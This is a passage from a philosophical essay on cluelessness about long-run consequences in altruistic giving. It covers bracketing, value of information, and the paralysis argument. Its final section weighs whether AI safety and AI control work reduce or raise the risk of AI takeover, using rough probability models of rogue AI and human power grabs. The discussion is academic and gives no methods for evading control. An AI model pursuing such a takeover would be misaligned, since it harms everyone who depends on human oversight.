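Regions also have no natural size, and the size can determine which option bracketing recommends. In the opening example, the nets' effect on the future as a whole lay between −75 and +15, and the donor set it aside. If she divides the future in two, she may be sure that the nets do 20 units of harm in the next century, and think that their effect after that lies between −55 and +35. The overall range is unchanged, but she can now set aside only the later period. The total for the two children and the next century is then 10 − 1 − 20 = −11, so top-down bracketing recommends Make-A-Wish. This closely resembles the problem of partitions for the principle of indifference.

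A third option is to bracket moments of a person's life. One commenter on Impartial Partially's essay gave a case that supports this. Someone can have a tasty snack, but only by leaving behind broken glass that will surface in a hundred years and injure a stranger. The act will also make a lasting dictatorship either more or less likely, and nobody can tell which. Since that change could affect the stranger far more than the cut, it is indeterminate whether the act makes her life as a whole better or worse. Bracketing whole people would therefore exclude her, leaving the pleasure of the snack to justify the act. Bracketing moments would still count the moment of injury, which seems right.

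DiGiovanni finds moments more plausible than whole lives as the source of an altruist's reasons. But our acts affect which moments occur even more than they affect which people exist. Some painful moments will occur only if a donation leads to a disaster, and others only if the donation prevents one, so the same deadlock arises.

One possible way out is to pair people across different futures. If Ana and Ben would play similar roles, the donor could treat them as one person who might have had either life, and set that person aside. This gives a verdict, but it requires her to decide which merely possible people are counterparts, and Impartial Partially argues that inventing a counterpart for Ana fits poorly with concern for individuals. The essay favors accepting that neither donation is better in such cases. This is consistent, but it gives up much of bracketing's appeal, since most real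 donations may well be cases like Ana's and Ben's.

### Bracketing moral views

DiGiovanni proposes applying the same method to moral views instead of people, which he calls metanormative bracketing. A view here combines a moral theory with standards for forming beliefs and a rule for making decisions. People unsure which view is right sometimes score each act on every view and average the scores, weighted by their credence in each. One view that leaves them clueless can make the average range too widely to guide them. Suppose a person gives credence 0.5 to a view on which kicking a puppy is worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000, and 0.5 to common-sense morality, which scores it at −10. The average then lies between −505 and +495, so she can't say that kicking the puppy is wrong, even though none of her views recommends it.

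Under metanormative bracketing, one sets aside the view that gives no verdict and follows common sense instead. This method applies top-down bracketing to views rather than people, and weights the remaining views by one's credence in them and by how much is at stake according to each. It is more principled than simply asserting that cruelty is wrong whatever one's theory implies. It also doesn't require the effects on people or places to be determinate, so the deadlock over future people doesn't prevent its use.

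However, the choice of unit remains a problem. If the donor splits her clueless view into several versions with precise credences, some may recommend kicking the puppy, in which case she can no longer set them all aside for giving no verdict. DiGiovanni answers that reasoning about moral uncertainty begins with the verdicts of whole views, so views are the natural unit. *Impartial Partially* points out a tension in this answer. If a view without a verdict gives no objection to either act, as DiGiovanni says, one should drop it at the start, as in bottom-up bracketing. But his top-down rule can keep the view if combining it with others gives a determinate result.

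The method also treats moral and factual doubts differently. A donor may be unsure whether the effects of her donation will fade within a century or dominate everything else. Because this is a doubt about facts, both possibilities belong to the same moral view, and she can't set aside the one that leaves her clueless. If she were instead unsure whether distant effects matter morally, she could set aside the view that they do. DiGiovanni accepts that some suspicion of this difference is fair.

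### Whether bracketing favours near-term causes

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing supports helping people soon over trying to shape the far future. We are generally less clueless about near effects, so distant ones are the first we set aside. They anticipate the objection that some distant outcomes, such as human extinction, are clearly bad, and reply that we may still not know which acts make extinction less likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more tempting, and publicising a catastrophic risk could give ideas to people who want to cause harm.

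Bracketing favours effects that the donor can assess, and these need not be near in time. In the example of the divided future, a harm spread over the next century counted against the nets. Bracketing also allows work against catastrophes. A programme that clearly lowered the chance of a deadly pandemic in the next ten years would benefit people alive now, and it might do more for them than bednets. The donor would need evidence that a specific programme has this effect, but she needs the same kind of evidence for nets.

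Metanormative bracketing supports near-term causes even less firmly. DiGiovanni tentatively thinks it favours them, because he finds the reasons for bracketing effects on people or places stronger than the reasons for acting on a precise best guess. But more is at stake on views that focus on the far future. A donor might give credence 0.5 to a view on which bednets are 10 units better than work against extinction, and only 0.1 to one on which they are 1,000 units worse. The combined score for bednets is 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −95, so she should fund the work against extinction. To avoid this, she has to give almost no credence to views with precise best guesses, or limit how far large stakes can outweigh low credence.

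Near effects can also conflict with each other. If saving a child does 10 units of good for her and between 5 and 30 units of harm to the animals she will eat, the sign of each effect is determinate, but the total lies between −20 and +5. In a similar example from Clifton, eating fewer animal products spares farmed animals but may increase the suffering of wild ones. In such cases neither form of bracketing gives a verdict, so an altruist who counts animal welfare may be unable to recommend bednets even after setting aside all effects beyond the child's lifetime.

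## Waiting, keeping options open and gathering information

Bracketing and the other decision rules take the donor's ignorance as given. She could instead put off the decision and try to learn more, or leave her money to someone who will know more. For people with precise credences, there is a well-developed theory of when this is worthwhile.

### What a study is worth

Suppose a donor is considering an act that does 100 units of good with probability 0.6 and 100 units of harm otherwise. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. If the donor first pays for a study that costs the equivalent of 10 units and always reveals whether the act is good, they can act only if it is. The expected value is then 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50.

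Less reliable studies are worth less:

| How often the study is right | What the donor does after a bad result | Expected value, less the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Nothing | 50 |
| 80% | Nothing | 30 |
| 70% | Nothing | 20 |
| 55% | Acts anyway | 10 |

If the study is right only 55 per cent of the time, a bad result lowers the probability that the act is good from 60 to about 55 per cent. The donor acts whatever the study finds, so she wastes the 10 units. A study can change her choice only if it is right more than 60 per cent of the time, and it is worth its cost only above 70 per cent.

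The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who has precise credences, updates them in the standard way and maximises expected value. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain why. Someone who looks at the evidence first can pick the best act for each possible finding, instead of the single act that is best on average across all of them, so their expected value is at least as high.

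Lewis applies the same reasoning when he advises investigating questions on which one's credences are fragile. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, he adds that some answers are useful for many decisions. For example, whether a larger population speeds up technology matters for nearly every health charity. Trammell points out that thinking has downsides too, so a donor who doesn't expect more thought to distinguish better options from worse ones soon enough should choose immediately. He also persuaded Lewis that clueless people may have all the relevant facts but not know how to put them together.

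### Irreversible choices

Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for postponing decisions that can't be undone, such as developing a wild valley. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Suppose the act in the example is irreversible, and that waiting a year reduces its effects by 5 per cent but reveals whether it is good. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 95 = 57, compared with 20 for acting now. If the donor waited without learning anything, the act would be worth 0.6 × 95 − 0.4 × 95 = 19. Economists call the difference that learning makes, 57 − 19 = 38, the quasi-option value of waiting. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this from the net value of waiting, 57 − 20 = 37, which also accounts for the loss from delay.

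The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains that the result requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Changing the example shows why:

- If the donor could stop the act after a year, when it had done only 5 units of harm, acting now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 5 = 58, slightly more than waiting.
- If she would learn nothing by waiting, she would lose one unit in expectation.
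- If she could learn only by trying the act, waiting would not help either. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that the original result concerns information that arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD notes that a policy's costs may be impossible to recover, such as money spent on equipment with only one use. For a donor, the clearest irreversible harm from waiting is that children die of malaria in the meantime. In the example, acting immediately is better if waiting a year would lose more than two-thirds of the act's effects.

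The donor can also give only part of her money. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions change when developers can choose how much land to develop. The donor might similarly learn something from a small donation without committing the rest of her money.

### Evidence that widens the range

Good's theorem doesn't extend to imprecise credences. New evidence can widen the range of someone's credences whatever the evidence turns out to be, an effect called dilation.

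In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each. A gambler knows that ten of the twenty marbles are black and the rest are white, but has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

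Now suppose someone offers to tell the gambler which urn the coin selected. Whichever urn it is, it might hold any number of black marbles, so once she knows, her credence in black will run from 0 to 1 and the value of the bet from −1 to 3. If she follows maximin, she will then refuse the bet and get nothing. Foreseeing this, she would pay up to 1 not to find out.

Similarly, a donor might know that a type of programme succeeds in half of all countries, but not how the successes are divided between democracies and dictatorships. Learning that the next programme will be in a democracy would then make her less sure what to do.

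Perfect information doesn't cause this problem. Iskandar (2026) proves in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that it never has negative value under maximin. If the gambler could learn the colour of the marble before betting, her expected gain would rise from 1 to 1.5.

One response to dilation is to ignore the evidence. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014), by Grünwald and Halpern, describes cases where ignoring evidence works much better than using it. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient has a 90 per cent chance of being ill, but has no idea how a symptom is related to the illness. If she takes the symptom into account, her credence that the patient is ill widens from 0.9 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Under the most cautious rule she then guesses at random, and is right half the time. If she ignores the symptom and assumes the patient is ill, she is right 90 per cent of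 the time.

Others would change how people update their beliefs, but an updating rule that avoids dilation may still be hard to accept. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), Gong and Meng describe the opposite problem, in which the range of probabilities narrows whatever one observes, as if knowledge came from nowhere. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) adds a further level of confidence about which probabilities are right. This largely removes dilation if a conjecture in the paper is true, but the evidence may not support any particular confidences either.

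Bradley and Steele keep the usual updating rule and examine the decision rule. They prove that maximality sometimes permits paying to avoid free evidence but never requires it, and they think this is enough to defend imprecise credences. They compare the gambler to a committee. Each member would want to learn which urn it was if she made the later decision alone, but she can't be sure what the committee will do with the information.

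Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, answers this by having the agent commit to a plan. Learning adds new plans without removing any old ones, since the gambler can still follow the plan of betting whichever urn it turns out to be. If she is certain to follow the plan that looked best beforehand, free evidence can't make her worse off. This seems the best reply, but it has the problem that Elga pointed out in Sally's case. The gambler has to go through with a bet even though she no longer prefers it to doing nothing.

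Imprecise credences can also make research more attractive. Suppose a donor's credence that the act in the first example is good runs from 0.4 to 0.7. The expected value of acting now then runs from −20 to +40, so maximality doesn't tell her whether to act. Iskandar recommends calculating a study's value under every probability function that the evidence allows. Here perfect information adds between 30 and 50 units. If a study that provides it costs 10 units, then under every function doing the study first is better than acting now or doing nothing.

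So a donor who can't tell whether to act may still be able to tell that she should investigate. But a fallible study would have to be right more than 80 per cent of the time to beat both alternatives under every function. Nobody has shown that research into effects over a thousand years is nearly that reliable.

### Saving, research and society's options

Patient giving means investing money now to give it away later. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, a fund grows more than elevenfold in 50 years. If there is also a 2 per cent chance each year that someone steals or misuses all of it, the expected amount is only about four times the original. New technology might make some projects cheaper in the meantime, although others will no longer be possible.

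Investment growth alone doesn't give a clueless donor a reason to save. If she can't tell whether a donation does more good than harm, she can't tell either whether one eleven times as large does. Her case for saving depends on later donors knowing more than she does and using that knowledge well.

She could also pay for the research that would help them. Aldred and Tremlett report that Vinding's competition essay suggested doing research to improve our estimates and building up resources that people can use for many purposes. The competition was a small investment in such research, since Aldred and Tremlett hoped it would find at least one new researcher worth funding for longer. The essays mostly failed to persuade the judges, but a week of essays is hardly a fair test of what years of research could achieve.

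A more ambitious proposal is to preserve society's ability to change course. An altruist who doesn't know what the best future looks like might still want later generations to be able to find out. Human extinction would permanently remove the chance to correct earlier mistakes, and so would a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Some people defend a pause in AI development on similar grounds.

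### Whether learning is an exception

These proposals face the same objection as other attempts to do good, because saving, research and delay have long-run effects too. An investment fund provides money to companies and may speed up economic growth. People can misuse published research, and institutions that keep options open may also keep bad governments in power. In the last calculation, the study was better than each alternative by at least 20 units. If its side effects could be worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000 units, it would no longer be clear that the study was better.

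The people who inherit the options may also use them badly. Suppose later generations will know whether the act in the first example is good, and let q be the probability that they use this knowledge well. If they use it well, they will act only if the act is good, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. If they use it badly, they will act only if the act is bad, which is worth −40. Leaving them the option is therefore worth 60q − 40(1 − q) = 100q − 40, which is positive only if q is above 0.4. A donor who can't say whether q is 0.3 or 0.7 doesn't know whether to preserve the option. Good's theorem doesn't help her, because it assumes that whoever receives the evidence will use it to pursue her aims.

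*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a comment posted on the EA Forum in August 2026, argues that this doubt goes too far. People with very different goals find many of the same things useful, such as staying alive, having resources and learning. If learning helps with almost any goal, we need a special explanation of why an impartial altruist can't tell whether it helps with hers. The comment acknowledges that learning has costs and dilation is possible, but says there is no apparent reason why either should be worse for altruists than for other people.

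In DiGiovanni's example, someone spends her free time thinking about whether an intervention is robust instead of about virtue ethics. This might make certain strategies more prominent in her mind, and she might try one that is worse than what she would otherwise have done. The commenter replies that one can tell such stories about learning for any purpose, and that her future self may be similar enough to her present self for her to trust its decisions. The commenter also suggests comparing learning with something that has little direct effect on the world, such as resting.

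In an EA Forum discussion thread from the same week, a participant asked DiGiovanni to compare killing the 100 people who could most reduce our uncertainty about which acts are better with giving those people $10 million that would otherwise pay for torture. DiGiovanni thought it would be very hard to deny that the grant is preferable all things considered, but he denied that a comparison of total consequences justifies this preference. When another participant asked whether such a comparison justified anything he had ever done, such as thinking more about the risk of doing harm, he said he thought not.

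His position is consistent but odd, because he holds that enough information would end our cluelessness but denies that we have any impartial reason to start gathering it. He could reply that the first steps may not help much. In the earlier example, five undiscovered considerations each had a 30 per cent chance of reversing our conclusion, which left it about 50.5 per cent likely to be right. Discovering two of them would raise that probability only to about 53 per cent, discovering four would raise it to 70 per cent, and discovering all five would make us certain. Most of the benefit comes from the last discoveries, and we don't know how many considerations are left.

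The value of studying is harder to judge for an impartial altruist than for a chess player. A chess player who studies openings can ignore the effects on the rest of the world, and she soon finds out whether she is winning more games. An impartial altruist has to count every effect that her own studying has on anyone, and she will never observe most of them.

Comparing learning with resting only partly avoids this problem. An evening of reading has few direct effects, but learning is useful only if it changes a decision, and it then has all the effects of that change. If a donor moves $1 million to another charity because of something she read, the long-run effects of her reading include those of moving the money. The value of her reading therefore depends on whether it tends to improve her decisions. She has some reason to expect this if she will make the decision herself and is studying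 a question on which there is good evidence, but much less reason to expect better decisions from a fund that strangers will spend a century from now.

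## Moral theories that limit which consequences count

A donor who can't judge the total effects of giving, saving or studying might doubt that right and wrong depend on total effects. Many moral theories count only the effects that the agent expects, that a reasonable person would foresee, or that the agent is responsible for. Unlike bracketing, which leaves out effects because the donor can't compare them, these theories leave out effects because of their account of what makes an act right.

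### Expected consequences

Jackson's case of the physician with three drugs shows why many consequentialists stopped judging acts by their actual results. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, the physician, Jill, acts wrongly by prescribing the safe drug, although she plainly should prescribe it. *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility* (Mason 2015) quotes Jackson's explanation that "the passage to action is the very business of ethics". A theory that Jill can act on has to start from what she believes or has evidence for.

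Expected-value theories handle random effects well because these effects contribute nothing to the difference in expected value between two acts. This also partly answers Feldman's complaint that expected value is too hard to compute. An agent who applied the rule literally to ten acts, each with a thousand possible outcomes, would need 10,000 probabilities and as many values. She can skip nearly all of this work if the outcomes cancel in pairs, as they do in the dictator stories. They don't cancel this way for bednets, so the complaint still holds there.

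The answer such a theory gives can depend on whether it uses the agent's actual beliefs or her evidence. If it uses her beliefs, a donor who is certain that the world is overpopulated gets a clear answer, and so does one who is certain of the opposite, but a third donor who has read the research and remains torn does not. It would be strange if people could escape cluelessness by not thinking about the question. A theory that uses evidence avoids this problem, but it gives none of the three donors a clear answer.

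Assigning probabilities to outcomes also doesn't settle how much each outcome matters. As *Consequentialism, ignorance, and uncertainty* points out, ordinary agents lack evaluative as well as factual knowledge, and a donor needs both to weigh the suffering of farmed animals against a child's life.

### Foreseeable consequences

Lenman would leave out any effect that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. We usually assign blame this way. We don't blame Midgley for the hole in the ozone layer, because no reasonable engineer in 1930 could have predicted it. A foreseeability theory therefore excludes consequences that nobody has thought of, which expected-value theories have to put into a catch-all category.

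A theory that counts only foreseeable effects needs a definition of "foreseeable", and *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) argues that none of the obvious ones works. If an effect counts only when the agent could know that it will happen, the theory permits reckless endangerment. If an effect counts only when its probability is above some fixed cut-off, the theory ignores how much is at stake. Suppose the cut-off is one in 10,000, and pressing a button brings you a small benefit with a slightly lower chance of killing someone. You then learn that, with the same probability, the button would kill a million people instead of one. The expected number of deaths has risen from about 0.0001 to about 100, but the risk still doesn't count under the theory because its probability is below the cut-off.

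The natural fix is to lower the cut-off as the stakes rise. The theory is then hard to distinguish from one that weighs outcomes by their probability, and it has the same trouble with conflicting reasons. A reasonable person can easily foresee that bednets may affect population size, but that doesn't mean she can tell whether the effect is good.

### Consequences one is responsible for

Mason traces several limits on consequentialism to what she calls the Responsibility Constraint, the requirement that a theory of right action be one on which agents could reasonably be responsible for acting rightly or wrongly. Suppose you could save someone's life only by beating the chess champion Karpov. You are physically able to make the winning moves, but you don't know what they are, so it would be odd to say that you act wrongly by losing. Similarly, you can't be responsible for distant effects that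 you neither know about nor control.

This excludes random effects, but some philosophers think we aren't responsible for some other consequences either. In an example from Bernard Williams, Pedro will shoot twenty people unless Jim shoots one of them. Williams held that if Jim refuses, Pedro, not Jim, makes the deaths happen. Mason doesn't endorse this view, but she thinks consequentialists could accept a limit like this and still be consequentialists.

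A donor who adopted this view might deny responsibility for some of the effects that trouble her. If a health ministry cuts its budget because foreigners are paying for nets, that is the ministry's choice. But charity workers also choose to hand out the nets, and parents choose to hang them over their children's beds. If other people's choices mean she isn't responsible for the harm, they seem to mean she isn't responsible for the benefit either.

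### Rightness that nobody can know

Consequentialists can also count every consequence and accept our ignorance of the long-run ones. Dorsey's comparison with scepticism about the external world supports this response. Hardly anyone who fails to refute the sceptic concludes that the world depends on our beliefs. This makes it harder for critics who believe in an independent world to justify rejecting consequentialism because of our ignorance.

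This is a good reply to anyone who infers that consequentialism is false merely because we can't know which acts are right by its standard. It is less effective against the complaint that consequentialism fails to guide us, since nobody expects realism to guide their actions. The doubts also differ because scepticism about the external world relies on far-fetched possibilities, such as a demon who deceives us, while ignorance about the next thousand years follows from ordinary facts about conception.

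Chappell thinks that whether we can track an effect can't settle whether it matters. He imagines that the gods give you a box and say only that opening it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. You have no more reason to open it than to leave it shut, but you should care enormously which it would do, and wish you knew. That wish is hard to explain if unforeseeable effects don't matter. The example supports Chappell's view that they do, but it leaves open whether "right" should describe the act that would turn out best or the one it makes sense to choose.

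Williamson (2022), in *On Cluelessness*, also rejects the idea that a moral principle is incorrect if well-meaning people can't use it. He still counts cluelessness against consequentialism, but thinks the objection should be about knowledge instead of guidance. Silva, in *Debunking Objective Consequentialism*, explains that common sense credits us with some justified beliefs about which acts are right, and that philosophers use those beliefs to work out which moral theory is true. If nobody has any idea which acts are right, consequentialists lose this evidence for their own theory.

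Closed scenarios do not help real donors, but they may help consequentialists test their theory. If consequentialists can know that it is right to soothe someone's pain in the last minute before all life ends, they can check whether their theory agrees with common sense about that act. They could then admit ignorance about nearly every real act and still keep some of their evidence. Slater argues that widespread ignorance does not make the theory less true, and suggests that our dissatisfaction with this answer may show what we demand from a moral theory. A donor presumably demands advice, so a theory that never gives her any may disappoint her even if it is true.

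### The Paralysis Argument

Non-consequentialists usually think that we have stronger reasons not to harm people than to help them. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that this view makes cluelessness a worse problem for non-consequentialists, although it may seem to protect them by giving them something other than total consequences to base decisions on.

A drive to the supermarket changes who is born, and some of those people will become drivers. On figures that MacAskill and Mogensen cite, an American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one new driver in a hundred will be in a fatal accident. Other accidents will never happen, because the people who would have caused them were never born. For a consequentialist, the deaths caused and the deaths prevented cancel out in expectation. A non-consequentialist can't say this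 if she accepts the following claims:

- The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it. Philosophers call this the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing.
- The reasons against harming people are also stronger than the reasons to benefit them. This explains why you may not drive over one person on a narrow path to reach five who are drowning.
- The reasons to benefit people yourself are no stronger than the reasons to let them receive the same benefit. If you could save one person with a vial of medicine, or leave it for someone else who will save five, you should leave it.
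- Unforeseeable harms and benefits are no more likely to follow from going out than from sitting still.

MacAskill and Mogensen add that an agent who doesn't know what will happen should weigh each outcome by its probability. Suppose that a harm counts as −2 if you do it and −1 if you allow it, that a benefit counts as +1 either way, and that each option leads to 1,000 unforeseeable harms and 1,000 unforeseeable benefits.

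| | Harms | Benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to the supermarket | −2,000 | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| Sitting still | −1,000 | +1,000 | 0 |

The benefit of buying groceries can't offset a difference of 1,000, and neither can saving a child's life, because the child's descendants will add further effects on the same pattern. The difference also grows in proportion to the number of effects, whereas the total in a random walk grows only with the square root of the number of steps. It seems to follow that we should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd and conclude that the usual non-consequentialist view has to change somewhere.

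### Ways out of paralysis

Several replies deny that the driver does the later harm. One is that other people's free choices intervene. But it would be wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator even if he could buy them elsewhere, and the most natural explanation is that the seller would take part in the harm. Another reply is that the causal chain is too convoluted. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the example of a magician's box containing millions of mechanisms nobody understands. If you press its button knowing that someone in the front row will end up dead as a result, you have killed her.

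One could also say that the driver doesn't intend the harm. Chappell discusses this suggestion, which he credits to David O'Brien, in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021). It draws on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm one intends, or uses as a means, is harder to justify than harm one merely foresees. The suggestion avoids paralysis, but the doctrine can't explain why most people think it wrong to drive over one person to reach five, since the driver neither intends that death nor uses it as a means. Chappell suspects that people are really responding to how vivid the victim is, which would be a poor reason to count some harms for more than others.

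An EA Forum essay, *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, objects that nobody has shown the asymmetry between harm and benefit to be strong enough for the paralysis argument. Having a child also leads to countless unforeseeable harms, yet most non-consequentialists think it permissible, perhaps because the benefits are so much larger. If the trip to the supermarket leads to 3,000 benefits instead of 1,000, its total rises to +1,000. But sitting still would also allow 3,000 benefits, which raises its total to +2,000, so driving is still worse by 1,000. The objection therefore works only if it is permissible to choose the worse option when its total is positive. Non-consequentialists often accept this when the better option is to help others at a sacrifice, but rarely when it is to avoid causing harm.

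The same essay has a more promising example. Eric is on his way to rob a bank, and you delay him by cutting him off in traffic. The robbery unfolds differently because of you. But even if the delay means that a different customer gets hurt, you don't seem to have harmed the victims, because you didn't make it any more likely that someone would get hurt.

In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) defends a principle that fits this verdict. If an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, judged in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In the table, harms from driving would then count as −1 each, so the two totals would be equal and the groceries would be the deciding factor.

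MacAskill and Mogensen reject a similar idea because of a case adapted from Frances Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance that will automatically run someone over whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Buying it would lower every resident's risk of dying, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong. This intuition is much weaker than the one about the narrow path. Towns already buy ordinary ambulances, which sometimes hit pedestrians because they travel fast, because they save far more people. Buying the special ambulance also differs from a trip to the supermarket, since it predictably adds a kind of killing that wouldn't otherwise occur. Unruh's principle seems the best reply to the argument. Williamson likewise answers the argument by refining the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing to give plausible verdicts under risk and uncertainty.

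However, a principle about risk helps only with random effects. A donor who has specific reasons to think that bednets will harm future people, and others to think that they will benefit them, can't claim that nobody's risk goes up. Take the earlier donation with a direct benefit of 10, long-run effects of +1,000 or −1,000, and a credence between 0.49 and 0.51 that they are good. For a consequentialist, its expected value ran from −10 to +30, and maximality permitted it. If harm counts double, the value under each function is

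10 + 1,000p − 2,000(1 − p) = 3,000p − 1,990,

which runs from −520 to −460. Donating is now worse than doing nothing under every function, and would remain so unless p were above about 0.66. Complex cluelessness leaves the consequentialist without an answer, but it can give a non-consequentialist a firm answer against giving.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different response. If an act aims to improve the long-run future, for example by preventing an engineered pandemic, its expected benefits may be large enough to justify the indirect harms. Nearly everything we did would then have to serve that aim, and non-consequentialists could no longer object that consequentialism is too demanding. According to the EA Forum essay, even this might not be permissible, because whatever helps humanity survive also makes a future full of suffering more likely. If harms count twice as much as benefits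 and the good and bad futures are equally large, the act would have to raise the chance of the good future by more than twice as much as it raises the chance of the bad one. This response also requires some knowledge of which acts improve the long-run future, and in *Maximal cluelessness* Mogensen himself found little evidence that efforts to prevent extinction work.

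## Judging whether an AI safety action helps or harms

Mogensen's doubt about efforts to prevent extinction also applies to AI safety, the field that tries to stop powerful AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Much of this work aims to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems that don't share human aims seize permanent control of the world. Nearly everyone would regard a takeover as terrible, but a particular attempt to prevent one could do more harm than good.

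### How safety work can backfire

The benefit and the harm of a safety action often have the same cause. For example, a technique that makes AI systems more obedient also makes them easier to sell.

| Action | Intended benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI systems do what people want | Fewer systems pursue aims of their own | Companies earn more and build stronger systems sooner |
| Testing systems and adding safeguards | Developers catch dangerous behaviour early | Good results make developers complacent |
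| Slowing the most careful developers | Safety research has time to catch up | Less careful developers take the lead |
| Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations | Fewer people can misuse it | Those organisations gain power that nobody can take back |
| Preventing extinction or takeover | People keep control of a long future | That future turns out to be bad |

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much well-intentioned work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the main danger of superintelligent AI is that it would give people power and make dangerous technologies easy to create, whether or not the AI goes out of control. If he is right, alignment research could succeed completely and still leave the world less safe, because an aligned system would also help someone who wanted to build a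 new weapon.

If an obedient AI system answers to one company or one government, preventing an AI takeover may help a small group of people take over instead. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that events other than existential catastrophes can have effects that last for astronomically long periods, including changes in values, institutions and who holds power. So the harm from concentrating power could last as long as the benefit of avoiding an AI takeover.

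The last row of the table depends on what the future would be like. MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, asks why we should expect safety work to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering more than it increases that risk. An AI with no interest in consciousness might kill everyone without creating further suffering, whereas a surviving civilisation might create a great deal. But a different AI might cause vast suffering because it wanted to, because simulating suffering was useful to it, or because it had to deal with other agents who cared about suffering. Someone mainly concerned with suffering therefore needs to know which kind of takeover the work prevents, and whether the worst futures in which civilisation survives would be easier to prevent by other means.

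*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) examines what follows if we are largely or completely ignorant of whether the long-term future is good on average. Under a strong form of this ignorance, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities. This is plausible because, in the extreme case where the distant future has an expected value of exactly zero, preventing extinction is worth only its benefit to people alive now. Lowering the risk by one in a billion would then save about eight lives in expectation. A donor with imprecise credences is in a worse position, because for her the value of the distant future is a wide range around zero rather than exactly zero.

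### Trading a takeover for something half as bad

Consider a programme that cuts the chance of an AI takeover by 1 percentage point. It also raises the chance of some other outcome, such as a lasting dictatorship, that is half as bad. Its supporters and critics agree on all this, but their estimates of the rise range from 0.2 to 3 points. If x is the rise in points, the net benefit is

1 − 0.5x,

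measured in points of takeover risk avoided. This is +0.9 if x is 0.2 and −0.5 if x is 3. The programme breaks even when x is 2.

Whether the programme looks good or bad therefore depends on the disputed side effect. More research into how well the programme prevents takeovers would help only if it changed that estimate a lot. Even if the programme cut the risk by 1.4 points instead of 1, the net benefit would still be negative at the top of the range. But research showing that x is below 2 would be enough to settle whether the programme helps or harms, even if the exact value of x remained unknown.

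The assumption that the other outcome is half as bad matters just as much:

| Badness of the other outcome, compared with a takeover | Net benefit if x is 0.2 | Net benefit if x is 3 | Break-even rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | +0.95 | +0.25 | 4 points |
| One third | +0.93 | 0 | 3 points |
| One half | +0.9 | −0.5 | 2 points |
| Equally bad | +0.8 | −2 | 1 point |

Anyone who thinks the dictatorship would be less than a third as bad as a takeover can support the programme for any value of x in the range. This is a judgement about values and how long dictatorships last, and no study of the programme could settle it.

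A defender of precise credences would take an average. Spreading credence evenly between 0.2 and 3 points gives an average rise of 1.6 points and a net benefit of +0.2. But if the highest estimate were 5 points, the sign of the net benefit would depend on how one spread credence. An even spread would give an average rise of 2.6 points and a net benefit of −0.3, while treating each doubling of x as equally likely would give an average of about 1.5 and a net benefit of +0.25. The problem of partitions can therefore change whether a best guess favours the programme.

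### DiGiovanni's model of AI control

DiGiovanni uses a more detailed model to argue that an apparently sensible safety action can't be shown to be better than doing nothing. His example is AI control, meaning methods for preventing AI systems from doing serious damage even if they have harmful aims. He assumes that what matters most is which of a few lasting states the world ends up in. In his model, work on AI control changes how likely each state is, but not how good it would be.

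He calls his estimates wild guesses. The changes in probability, in percentage points, and the values are:

| Lasting state | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A rogue AI fixes its values and settles space | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent people fix theirs and settle space | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent people do so | Whatever makes the changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

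Each range reflects a doubt about the programme or the future. Control work might raise the chance of a rogue AI by speeding up capabilities, making companies complacent, or attracting people who would have reduced the risk more effectively elsewhere. The chance of "anything else" could rise if the work intensified a race that led to a war with new weapons of mass destruction.

It is uncertain whether a future controlled by people would be better than one controlled by an AI. People might think less carefully than an AI before fixing their values, or might cooperate less, and some human motives are frightening. If nobody from Earth settles space, an alien civilisation might, and the results could be better or worse.

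To find the total effect, one multiplies each change in probability by the value of that state and adds the results. In one of his cases, control work lowers the chance of a rogue AI by 2 points and raises the chance of benevolent control by 1 point. Malevolent control becomes 0.1 points more likely and everything else 0.9 points more likely. With values of 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the total is

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

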